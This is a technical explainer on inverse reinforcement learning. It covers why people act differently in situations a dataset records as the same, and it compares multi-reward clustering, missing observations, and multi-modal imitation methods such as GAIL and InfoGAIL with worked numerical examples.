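# Why people act differently in the same recorded situation: several reward functions or missing observations in inverse reinforcement learning

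## Why the same recorded situation can lead to different actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, and looks for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000, and researchers have since applied it to helicopter flight, taxi routes, animal behaviour and medical treatment. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is a Google Maps model whose reward function has 360 million parameters and was fitted to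 data from 110 million trips.

People often act differently in situations that a dataset records as the same. Some methods account for this by inferring several experts, modes of behaviour or reward functions. Another explanation is that everyone has the same reward function, but people respond to things they can see that the dataset doesn't record.

### Decisions, policies and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the setting as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s (the situations), a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything that matters, a requirement that is hard to meet with a hospital database.

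A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if each state has one action with probability 1. A trajectory is one recorded episode, a sequence of states and actions, and the person or agent who produced it is the demonstrator, often called the "expert" in methods that assume near-optimal behaviour. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the demonstrator can expect afterwards.

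Someone who maximises expected reward in a fully known MDP always takes the same action in a given state, unless several actions are tied for best. Rawat and Rust call this statistical model degenerate because it cannot explain why different individuals in the same observed state typically make different choices. If a dataset contains even one suboptimal action, the model assigns the whole dataset probability zero.

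The usual repair is the softmax policy, also known as the Boltzmann policy:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the actions b available in the state. Better actions are more likely, and no action is impossible. The temperature τ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. As τ approaches zero the policy becomes deterministic, and at very high temperatures choices become almost uniformly random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and identifies the assumptions that single it out. An important one is that the odds between two actions do not depend on which other actions are available, which is reasonable when the actions are independent of one another but fails when some are near-duplicates. One common version of the model uses the ordinary optimal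 Q, and the other uses a "soft" Q, which adds a bonus for keeping choices random. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat them as separate models of behaviour. The two coincide for a one-off decision, because Q is then just the reward.

To fit the model, the analyst gives the reward function adjustable parameters θ and looks for the values that maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

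L(θ) = Σ_n Σ_t log π_θ(a_nt | s_nt)

Here n counts episodes and t counts time steps. Each candidate reward implies values Q, the values imply action probabilities, and the probabilities give a score.

The best score does not belong to one reward function alone. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall Ng and Russell's observation that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain the demonstrations, because every action is then optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds two more sources of ambiguity: rescaling a reward changes nothing, and two really different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal. The softmax policy disposes of the all-zero reward, which would predict every action equally often, but plenty of ambiguity survives. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference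 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe it exactly. With the temperature fixed at 1 and the transition probabilities and discount factor known, a reward r′ produces the same behaviour as r if and only if

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s, a]

for some function c of the state. One member of this set is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the behaviour itself. So there is always a reward that fits perfectly and merely restates what people did. The temperature has to be fixed by convention, since doubling both the reward and τ leaves the policy as it was.

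Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard models, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. This ambiguity concerns which reward explains a single policy. When people act differently in the same recorded state, the first question is whether a single policy over the recorded states is the right thing to explain.

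### Doctors and an unrecorded blood pressure

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of all patients, and treatment B is best for those with high blood pressure. The doctors know each patient's reading and always choose the best treatment for it. The dataset includes the treatments but not the blood pressure.

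Suppose there are 1,000 patients, that the record shows nothing else to tell them apart, and that each receives one treatment. The analyst then sees a single state in which doctors gave A 250 times and B 750 times. If p is the model's probability of B, the log-likelihood is

750 ln p + 250 ln(1 − p)

which is greatest at p = 0.75. Under the softmax policy the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by the temperature. At temperature 1 this gives

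r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Rewards of 0 and 1.10 fit exactly as well as rewards of 5 and 6.10, because only the difference between the rewards affects the fit. At temperature 2, the fitted difference would be 2.20.

The log-likelihood at this best fit is about −562, compared with −693 for guessing by coin toss and 0 for perfect prediction, so the fitted model predicts better than chance but far from perfectly. Although no doctor made a mistake, an analyst who takes the softmax as a model of mistakes will conclude that B is the better treatment for patients in this state and that the doctors chose wrongly a quarter of the time. (Benac and colleagues write that a quarter of the *doctors* would look suboptimal, but every doctor in their example follows the same rule, so it is a quarter of the decisions.)

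A richer reward function, such as a large neural network, can't help a policy predict which action was taken when the recorded situations are the same. The full state is a pair (x, x̃), where x is the recorded part and x̃ the unrecorded part, and any policy fitted to the record takes x as its input. If two entries have the same x but different actions, a deterministic policy matches at most one of them, regardless of the amount of data or the choice of reward over x and the action a. In the example, the best deterministic rule gives everyone B and is wrong for 250 patients. A softmax policy can give both actions some probability, but the two probabilities must sum to 1. For one patient who got A and one who got B, a policy that gives A probability p predicts both correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. Including earlier parts of the trajectory in the policy's input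 helps only where those parts differ, and the example has no earlier parts.

### Three readings of one split

The 75/25 split admits at least three explanations.

If the variation is noise, all the doctors want the same thing and B is better for patients in this state. The quarter of choices that were not B would then be mistakes, which are more likely because the difference in reward is modest.

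If several reward functions explain the data, three quarters of the decisions come from sources whose reward favours B and one quarter from sources whose reward favours A. Each group may be entirely consistent with its own reward. Methods that infer several reward functions from one dataset are called multi-task or multi-intention IRL. Multi-modal IRL is closely related and infers several distinct patterns of behaviour.

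If a missing observation explains the difference, the doctors share one reward function, which depends on the patient's unrecorded blood pressure. Action A has a higher reward than B when the pressure is low and a lower one when it is high. The doctors agree with one another and act well, but their actions differ because their patients' blood pressure differs. Benac and colleagues base their method on this idea and look for the least unrecorded information that would make the recorded actions look near-optimal.

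With a single decision per patient, each of these accounts predicts treatment A for a quarter of the patients, so the record gives no reason to prefer one to another. Benac and colleagues say that the preference comes from prior belief, specifically whether one is more inclined to doubt the doctors or the data collection. They assume that the doctors are reliable and doubt the data. That assumption seems reasonable for trained clinicians, but it would be less so for learner drivers, for example.

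The noise reading and the missing-observation reading are also closely related, because the softmax formula can be derived from either. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, the estimation of preferences from sequences of decisions, derived it without assuming any mistakes. In their model, each action a has an extra utility term, or "shock", ε(a), which van der Laan and colleagues describe as "observed by the agent but not by the analyst". The person always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the analyst exactly like a softmax policy.

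In the doctors' case, a doctor gives A whenever ε(A) exceeds ε(B) by more than 1.10, which happens a quarter of the time with Gumbel shocks. The formula and the estimated reward gap are unchanged, but none of the decisions is an error. A fitted reward gap of ln 3 therefore cannot by itself show that a quarter of the decisions were wrong, because that conclusion depends on how the analyst interprets the randomness.

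The economists' model doesn't fully account for the missing blood pressure, though, because it assumes that the shocks at each decision are independent of earlier ones, given the recorded state. Rawat and Rust call this a restrictive assumption that economists adopt for computational reasons. A patient whose blood pressure is low on Monday may well have low blood pressure on Tuesday, so the two days' treatments will tend to agree, whereas independent shocks would leave them unrelated.

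### What the demonstrator saw

Hidden context is a general term for anything that affected the behaviour but is absent from the learner's input, such as a patient's blood pressure or which doctor was on duty. "Missing observation" is a narrower term for a fact about the situation that the demonstrator saw but the dataset does not contain.

In partial observability, as Benac and colleagues use the term, the demonstrator also did not see the missing fact. If the doctors had never measured blood pressure, it could not have guided their choices, except through a visible symptom that goes with it, and the 75/25 split would need another explanation. Giving B to a patient with low blood pressure would then be a poor choice in hindsight, but possibly a sensible one given the evidence the doctor had.

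Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, model both hidden variables that the expert sees and hidden variables that the expert doesn't, using airline ticket pricing as an example. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset leaves out, so these are missing observations. Changes in operating costs also affect the final ticket price, but these costs are not in the dataset and the experts don't know them when they make their decision. Because the dataset records the final price as the action, some of the variation in recorded actions comes from costs and not from the experts' choices. A learner that attributes all of this variation to expert knowledge will wrongly infer that the experts responded to costs they could not see.

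If the demonstrator and the learner observe different things, the demonstrations can mislead the learner even when they agree with one another. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot learner does not observe. The robot learns the detour and keeps taking it after the obstacle is gone.

Besides missing facts and stable differences in what people want, variation can come from false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows how a learner that assumes a demonstrator's beliefs are correct can then infer a reward that mixes goals with beliefs. Demonstrators also differ in skill, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimate each one's level of expertise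 from the data. *Imitating the Imperfect* does so even in a test where only about a tenth of the demonstrated behaviour was optimal. Someone who is still learning the task will also act differently in the same state from one week to the next, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case.

Goals can also change within a single episode. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, analyse thirsty mice in a maze and recover three alternating aims: finding water, heading home and exploring. At the same junction, a mouse may turn towards the water at one moment and towards the entrance at another, and a single fixed reward over positions mixes the two aims. However, the mice could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk has a good reason to leave. Its behaviour could therefore be explained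 either by a change of goal or by a constant goal and a record of positions that leaves out the time since its last drink.

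## The view that there are several reward functions

The case for inferring several reward functions starts with the fact that people want different things. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, collected games from four players of a *Mario Bros.* simulator. All four tried to reach the end of the level. One liked collecting coins but avoided killing enemies, another killed enemies but avoided coins, a third was good at both, and a fourth avoided both. Choi and Kim's method recovered a reward for the coin collector in which a coin was worth 1.00 and a kill −0.81. In the main reward for the enemy killer, a kill was worth 1.00 and a coin −1.00.

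The average of those two rewards is about 0.10 for a kill and zero for a coin. A player with that reward would be nearly indifferent to both, and none of the four plays like that. A single reward fitted to the pooled games need not equal this average exactly, but it must have one value for coins and one for enemies, and any choice of values makes much of at least one player's deliberate play look like error.

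Fitting a separate reward to each trajectory would avoid pooling, but Choi and Kim point out that one trajectory may hold too little data to determine a reward reliably. Multi-task IRL therefore groups trajectories that seem to share a reward and fits one reward to each group. The grouping is difficult because it depends on knowing the rewards, which are themselves fitted to the groups.

### Sorting and fitting by turns

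Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, introduced what became the standard solution to this. Their opening example is a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to work for a meeting on another. If the driver labelled each trip with its purpose, the data would split into separate IRL problems, but people rarely supply such labels. The missing label is a latent variable, which the model must infer because the data do not record it.

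Their model is a mixture model, in which each trajectory comes from one of K sources with unknown proportions. Source j has a share ρ_j of the trajectories and a reward function

r_j(s, a) = θ_j · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is a list of features, such as whether the car has just hit something, and θ_j gives the weight of each feature. The method, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from random shares and weights and then alternates between two steps.

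The E-step holds the rewards fixed and works out how probable it is that each trajectory came from each cluster. Every reward implies a softmax policy π_j, so the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j is

z_ij = ρ_j Π_t π_j(a_it | s_it) / Σ_k ρ_k Π_t π_k(a_it | s_it)

The numerator is the cluster's share times the probability that its policy would take all the recorded actions. The denominator makes the probabilities for one trajectory sum to 1.

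Suppose two clusters have equal shares and a trajectory has three steps. The first cluster's policy gives the recorded actions probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.648. The second gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.036. The equal shares cancel, so the probability that the trajectory belongs to the first cluster is 0.648/(0.648 + 0.036), or about 0.95. If the first cluster had only a tenth of the trajectories, that probability would be two thirds. Longer trajectories give more decisive assignments because the evidence multiplies. These three steps favour the first cluster by 18 to 1, and another three like them would make it 324 to 1.

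The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and updates everything else. Each cluster's new share is the average of its membership probabilities, ρ_j = Σ_i z_ij / N, where N is the number of trajectories. Its new feature weights are those that maximise

Σ_i z_ij Σ_t log π_θ(a_it | s_it)

This is the ordinary IRL log-likelihood with each trajectory weighted by its membership. The example trajectory has weight 0.95 when the method refits the first reward and 0.05 when it refits the second.

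Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit the weights by gradient ascent, changing them step by step in the direction that raises the score. They replace the ordinary optimal Q with a version in which the demonstrator's later actions also follow the softmax policy, which makes the score a smooth function of the weights.

As long as each M-step improves the fit, the two steps together never lower the likelihood of the data, but they can stop at a local maximum. The random start matters because if all the clusters began with the same reward, the E-step could not separate them and they would stay identical.

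When a new trajectory ξ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each reward, Pr(θ_j | ξ), by the same calculation as the E-step. A system that has to act then uses the averaged reward

r′(s, a) = Σ_j Pr(θ_j | ξ) r_j(s, a)

With the numbers above, the averaged reward is 0.95 times the first reward plus 0.05 times the second. Averaging is justified because a policy's expected total reward is a sum, over states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each state times the reward for taking it there. The policy that does best on average over the possible rewards therefore also does best on the averaged reward.

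This argument needs the rewards to be on a common scale, which IRL does not provide. With the temperature fixed, IRL infers a reward with large differences between actions for a group that behaves very consistently, and a flatter reward for a more erratic group. The consistent group then affects the average more than its probability warrants, even though its consistency doesn't prove that it cares more.

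### Puddles and bad drivers

The first test of the clustering used a 5 × 5 grid with a start, a goal and some puddles. One simulated expert walked around the puddles to the goal and supplied 5 trajectories, and another ignored the puddles and supplied 7. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set K, the number of clusters, to 5, which was more than they needed. After ten rounds the algorithm had produced two distinct policies and three copies of them, so the extra clusters did no harm. One trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles was also compatible with avoiding them, and after the first round the method reasonably gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the expert who avoided puddles.

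The weighted fit can also infer a preference from a coincidence. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave their IRL algorithm a single path that reached the goal without touching a puddle, and it inferred a dislike of puddles. The path was also one of many equally short routes, so someone indifferent to puddles might have taken it. But maximum likelihood selects the reward function that makes the data most probable, and an aversion to puddles makes that particular path more probable. The same error can occur in a cluster with only a few trajectories.

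The second test used a simulated three-lane highway with room to drive off the road on either side. One human subject imitated four driving styles, in recordings lasting ten seconds to two minutes. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, while "Student" avoided collisions but allowed leaving the road. "Demolition" hit every car and stayed on the road, while "Nasty" hit every car and allowed leaving it. The researchers clustered these recordings with K set to 6, showed the system a new trajectory in the Student style, and used the Student's reward to measure how well the system then drove.

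The clustered version made much better use of the data than either alternative. Learning from the new trajectory alone ignored everything already recorded, and treating all the recordings as one expert's mixed the careful driver with the one who hits every car. This is direct evidence that pooling recordings harms learning when the goals differ. In both tests, though, the researchers built in the different goals, so the results show that the method can find several rewards when they exist, but not whether a given dataset contains several.

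### When nobody knows how many rewards there are

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method requires a value for K. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid this by giving each demonstration its own reward function. Each demonstration still affects the rewards inferred for the others, because the method treats all the rewards as drawn from a common distribution, which it also infers. If most people in the data dislike puddles, the method will lean toward inferring the same dislike from a short, ambiguous recording. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note that the same mathematics covers one expert doing several tasks and several experts doing one task in their own ways.

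Their simplest algorithm draws a candidate population at random, then draws from it a reward and a level of consistency for each demonstration. It computes how probable the recorded actions would be under each draw, then averages the rewards over many draws, giving more weight to those that made the actions more probable. In one version the reward values are positive and sum to 1 over the states. This separates what people want from how reliably they pursue it, which deals with the problem of scale in the averaged reward. They also find the softmax "awkward and hard to justify" and offer an alternative. The analyst states how far short of optimal the demonstrator is likely to fall, and the method looks for rewards under which the observed policy falls short by about that much.

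This approach does not determine which demonstrations belong together. To cluster them without fixing the number of clusters K, Choi and Kim used a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that always allows another cluster. Their sampler takes the trajectories one at a time. It proposes an existing cluster with a probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, or a new cluster with a probability proportional to a constant α. If the other 11 trajectories of a dataset are in clusters of 6 and 5 and α is 1, the proposals have probabilities 6/12, 5/12 and 1/12. The sampler always accepts a move that makes the trajectory more probable, and it accepts other moves with a probability proportional to how probable they make the trajectory. Between these reassignments, it adjusts the reward function of each cluster.

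Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that a new trajectory comes from one of the known clusters. Choi and Kim also allow for a reward function that nobody in the data has shown, and give it a prior probability of α/(α + M), where M is the number of trajectories already seen.

They compared the two methods on a highway with three simulated drivers. They measured how much value, under the driver's own reward, a system would lose by acting on the learned reward. The Dirichlet process method lost about 0.35 and found 3.1 to 3.3 clusters on average. EM lost 0.89 with K set to 6 and 4.53 with K set to 3, the true number. Fitting every trajectory separately lost only 0.52. With K set to 3, EM found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it must often have grouped different drivers together, and without spare clusters it had little chance to recover.

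The *Mario* games were harder to cluster. There were three games from each of four players, and the Dirichlet process sorted them into five clusters, which shows that the number of clusters is not a reliable count of the players. The process put one of the coin collector's games with the all-round player's games and divided the enemy killer's games between two clusters. EM did worse even after 100 restarts.

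Some researchers have a good practical reason to use several reward functions, but make no claim about how many things the demonstrator wants. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) divides the observations into groups because a single reward function that explains all of them may be complicated and take a lot of computation to find, while each group needs only a simple one.

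Choi and Kim's method, like EM, builds rewards as weighted sums of features the analyst chose. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) replaced these sums with neural networks and kept the rule that allows a new cluster at any time.

### Different behaviour, same goal

Clustering by reward is different from clustering by behaviour. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) show this most clearly in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*. In their puddle world, three agents all avoid the puddles. One always sets off upwards, one always sets off downwards, and the third picks at random. The first two never choose the same action in the starting state, but they have the same reward and both routes are optimal for it, so it would be wrong to infer two goals from their two actions.

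Their setting also differs from the earlier ones in that each trajectory is labelled with the person who produced it. They don't know which people share a goal, but they fix the number of goals in advance. They also assume that nobody can experiment in the environment or simulate it, which is usually the case with road traffic or patients.

The method starts by fitting a policy to each person's actions. If that policy is optimal for some reward, the gradient of its expected total reward with respect to the policy's parameters should be zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is also a weighted sum, with one term per feature. The method looks for weights that make the terms cancel, allowing for sampling error in each term, and runs EM over people with the resulting likelihoods. It took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the 2011 method, because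 it never has to solve for the best behaviour under a trial reward.

It grouped the agents more accurately than the 2011 method as well, and the grouping improved the reward estimates. The method could not recover the right feature weights from the agent that always went up until it combined that agent with the one that always went down. These results count both for and against the several-rewards view. Differences in behaviour can be a poor guide to the number of goals, and pooling is valuable when people share one.

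Ramponi and colleagues then applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to infer why each reposted what it did. With the number of clusters set to three, one group put most weight on popularity and consisted of a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. The grouping looks sensible, but the researchers did not know which posts each user had seen, so they assumed that a user sees any given post from a followed account with probability 0.01. A random draw therefore replaces the missing observation, and some of the apparent difference in taste between accounts could come from differences in what their users saw.

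People with different goals also do many of the same things. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, use the example of a driver with three possible destinations whose routes begin on the same road and share every state and action up to the first exit. If each cluster gives "stay on the road" a probability of 0.9, that factor cancels in the E-step because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so even a hundred shared steps do not change the cluster probabilities. Bighashdel and colleagues show that some deep methods, which infer a latent code for each mode of behaviour instead of clustering, give shared steps a lower reward even when the learner copies them perfectly. Their own method keeps the EM clustering but trains a network to estimate the E-step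 probabilities, because calculating them exactly takes too much computation in large environments.

### Goals that change on the way

All of these methods give each trajectory a single reward. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the reward change within a trajectory. Their EM algorithm learns K rewards and, for each state, the probability of switching from one reward to another. If those probabilities are set so that the reward never changes, the method reduces to that of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. The switching probabilities can also depend on recorded features that may trigger a change. In one test, a simulated traveller who met a barrier gave up and turned for home 27% of the time, and the method predicted this correctly even for a barrier absent from the training trajectories.

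The motivating example in Nguyen and colleagues' paper is a driver who is taking the highway to a food centre for lunch and changes to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. They treat this as a change of intention, with one reward function for each route. But the toll changes the price of the highway, while the driver still wants lunch and presumably still cares about time and money.

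Nguyen and colleagues reject combining the several rewards into one because the features that trigger a switch vary over time. A system learns the values of these features only when it reaches the relevant state, so it cannot plan with them in advance. Nguyen and colleagues also reject treating the current reward as a hidden part of the state, because the trajectories do not reveal how the hidden part relates to what the expert observes. These are good reasons for a system to work with several rewards, but they concern the information available to the learner and do not establish whether the driver has more than one reward.

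In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) applied switching rewards to animal behaviour. They assume that intentions follow a Markov chain, so the next intention depends only on the present one. Their data include the same maze recordings that Sheng and colleagues later used. For mice short of water, they recovered two intentions, named "thirsty" and "tired". "Thirsty" dominated early and gradually gave way to "tired". Mice with free access to water showed "exploring" and "tired" instead. The method predicted behaviour better than an earlier one in which goals blend smoothly into one another, which suggests that the changes are abrupt.

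They also studied nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave a reward. Once a mouse was choosing correctly about three quarters of the time, the experimenters moved the reward to the other spout. The statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because that made more biological sense. In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout after a reward, switched after no reward, and were right 86% of the time. In "disengaged", they stayed after a reward but chose at random after no reward. In "exploration", they tended to switch spouts whether or not they had just been rewarded, mostly for a few trials after the reward moved.

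These may not be three goals. The recorded state held only the last three choices and outcomes, and a mouse that wanted water all along, but had become unsure which spout was giving it, would also try both. But thirst and simple tracking of which spout gives water can't easily explain why a mouse would leave a spout that has just given it water. The data do seem to contain distinct strategies, but that doesn't by itself show that each strategy has its own reward function.

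A Markov chain has no memory, so it cannot represent an animal that gives up after the fifth setback but not the first. Adding recent history to the state is one remedy, but two steps of history turn the maze's 127 positions into 16,129 states. Sheng and colleagues instead use a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory. At each step it outputs a probability for each intention, and EM combines these probabilities with how well each reward explains the action.

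They tested this on a simulated traveller with a hidden frustration counter. Each encounter with a barrier raised the chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. On the reward for giving up, the recurrent method had an error of 5.60, against 6.12 for the Markov chain and 6.74 for a single reward. On the reward for reaching the goal, the single reward had the lowest error, 2.06 against 2.40 for the recurrent method, although the paper's main text says the recurrent method had the lowest error on both. The single reward fitted the aim of reaching the goal well but missed the aim of giving up entirely, which is how pooling typically fails.

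### The methods in 2026

Work up to 2024 established most of the techniques. More recent methods handle more realistic data, and they have made choosing K, the number of reward functions, look harder than before.

Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They believe this is the first use of multi-intention IRL on a large robotics dataset. With K set to 4, the intentions matched recognisable phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling with small adjustments. To apply the method, they had to reduce every camera image to one of 2,048 states and every movement to one of 32 actions. A single recorded state may therefore cover both a full gripper and an empty one. A person who wants to move the object will act differently in these two cases, even though their goal is the same.

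The number of intentions could not be determined from the fit. The typical probability the model gave to the recorded action in held-out data rose from about 0.08 with one reward to 0.44 with six, and had not levelled off. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four because adding more split the recordings into fragments they could not name. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. Unless the scoring withholds that action, the network can select the intention that suits it, and this is easier with more intentions to choose from. In the maze, Sheng and colleagues used three intentions where Zhu and colleagues had used two.

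*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without K. It criticises deep methods that sort behaviour and learn rewards in a single step with a fixed number of categories. Its method first trains a network to place similar trajectories close together, then groups them and solves an ordinary IRL problem for each group. In the paper's tests, this method beat a leading deep method at both clustering and reward learning, and it makes new kinds of behaviour easier to add. But because it groups trajectories by behaviour alone, the two agents who walk round the puddles in opposite directions could well land in different groups, each with its own reward learned from half the data.

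Researchers have also applied these methods in education and medicine. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) applies EM clustering to students' decisions in tutoring software and finds that it predicts those decisions better than single-reward methods do. A second method, which lets the reward change within a trajectory, outperforms the alternatives on one educational and three clinical datasets. The main evidence for both methods is their predictive accuracy. Islam also ran a live classroom trial, with good results for learning, but its policy came from the underlying single-reward method without the clustering.

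*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) comes closer to a shared reward. It groups unlabelled trajectories by the preferences of the experts who produced them, but learns one set of hard constraints for all the experts.

### Who is supposed to be behaving

"Several reward functions" can mean many people who each have a fixed goal, one person with a different goal in each episode, or one person whose goal changes partway through an episode. The algorithms for these cases are often similar, so it is easy to lose track of which case a method assumes.

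| Method | Who is assumed to be behaving | Each reward belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | One person with a goal per episode, or several people | An episode |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | One person doing several tasks, or several people doing one task | An episode |
| Choi and Kim | One or more people, not identified in the data, each with a fixed goal | An episode |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Many people with fixed goals, identified in the data | A person |
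| Bighashdel and colleagues | One or more people with a goal per episode and partly shared routes | An episode |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One person switching, with the chance of a switch depending on the place | Part of an episode |
| Zhu and colleagues | One animal switching, without memory of earlier goals | Part of an episode |
| Sheng and colleagues | One animal or person switching, depending on the history so far | Part of an episode |

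The assumption that there are several reward functions is easiest to defend when each person keeps the same one over time. If the data identify the players and each player's style stays the same from game to game, a lasting difference in taste is a natural explanation. The assumption is harder to defend when the same person appears to want different things on different days, because whatever changed between the days may be a fact about the world that the data don't record.

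The driver from 2011 is such a case. Let k be 1 on the day of the shopping trip and 2 on the day of the meeting. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues infer two rewards, r_1(s, a) and r_2(s, a), which are equivalent to a single reward R(s, k, a) that depends on the situation, the action and k. The E-step, the M-step and the fit are identical, and only the meaning of k differs. It can represent what the driver wants that day or whether a meeting starts in twenty minutes. In the second case, the driver may have weighed safety against lateness in the same way on both days. The driver knew about the meeting but the dataset does not include it, so it meets the definition of a missing observation.

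Even the highway experiment allows this reading. A single human subject produced all four styles, and the driver the subject had to imitate changed between recordings. That change, rather than any fact about the traffic, explains why the subject avoided every car in one recording and hit every car in the next.

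## The view that there are several modes of behaviour

Many researchers who study variable behaviour assume only that the data contain several distinct patterns, called modes, and that a learner should reproduce each one instead of blending them. They make no claim about what people want. A driver who sometimes overtakes on the left and sometimes on the right shows two modes, whatever the reason for the choice.

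Most work on multiple modes of behaviour belongs to imitation learning, which aims to learn a policy that behaves like the demonstrator. Multi-modal imitation usually feeds a latent variable straight into the policy, and any reward it learns is a by-product. EM clustering instead uses the latent variable to select a reward function and derives the behaviour from that reward.

### Training a policy against a classifier

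Many multi-modal methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy π. The other, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the policy and not from the demonstrations. The objective is

min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

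E_π is an average over the policy's states and actions, and E_E is an average over the demonstrators'. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the total, which makes D better at telling the two sources apart, and adjusting the policy to lower the total. If the policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrators do, the best possible D outputs one half everywhere.

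A single policy trained this way can fail on mixed data. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) found this in *InfoGAIL* with recordings of a simulated racing car overtaking another vehicle on either side. The GAIL policy passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. The discriminator scores each state-action pair separately, so a policy can do well by matching most of the individual moments without ever completing a pass on the left. A second difficulty is that the policy draws each steering command from a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. For any one camera image, it cannot make both left and right likely without also making likely the middle, where the other car is.

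### A code that can be read off the behaviour

Li and colleagues' remedy is to add a latent code c, a category that selects a mode, so the policy becomes π(a | s, c). At the start of each simulated episode, the algorithm draws c from a fixed distribution p(c) and keeps it until the episode ends.

Nothing in the GAIL objective makes the policy use the code, though. A policy that behaved identically for every c could score just as well. Li and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between the code and the trajectory τ, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the code:

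I(c; τ) = H(c) − H(c | τ)

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the behaviour, and H(c | τ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Calculating the second quantity requires the exact probability of each code given a trajectory, which is not available. A third network, Q(c | τ), estimates it instead. An imperfect estimate can only lower the average log-probability of the true code, so

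L_I(π, Q) = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

and raising L_I raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the behaviour gives no clue, the best Q assigns each code one half and L_I is zero. If Q always gives the true code a probability of 0.9, L_I is 0.69 + ln 0.9, or about 0.59. The full objective is

min_{π,Q} max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L_I(π, Q) − λ₂H(π)

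In practice Q looks at one state and action at a time, because whole trajectories of images would take too much computation.

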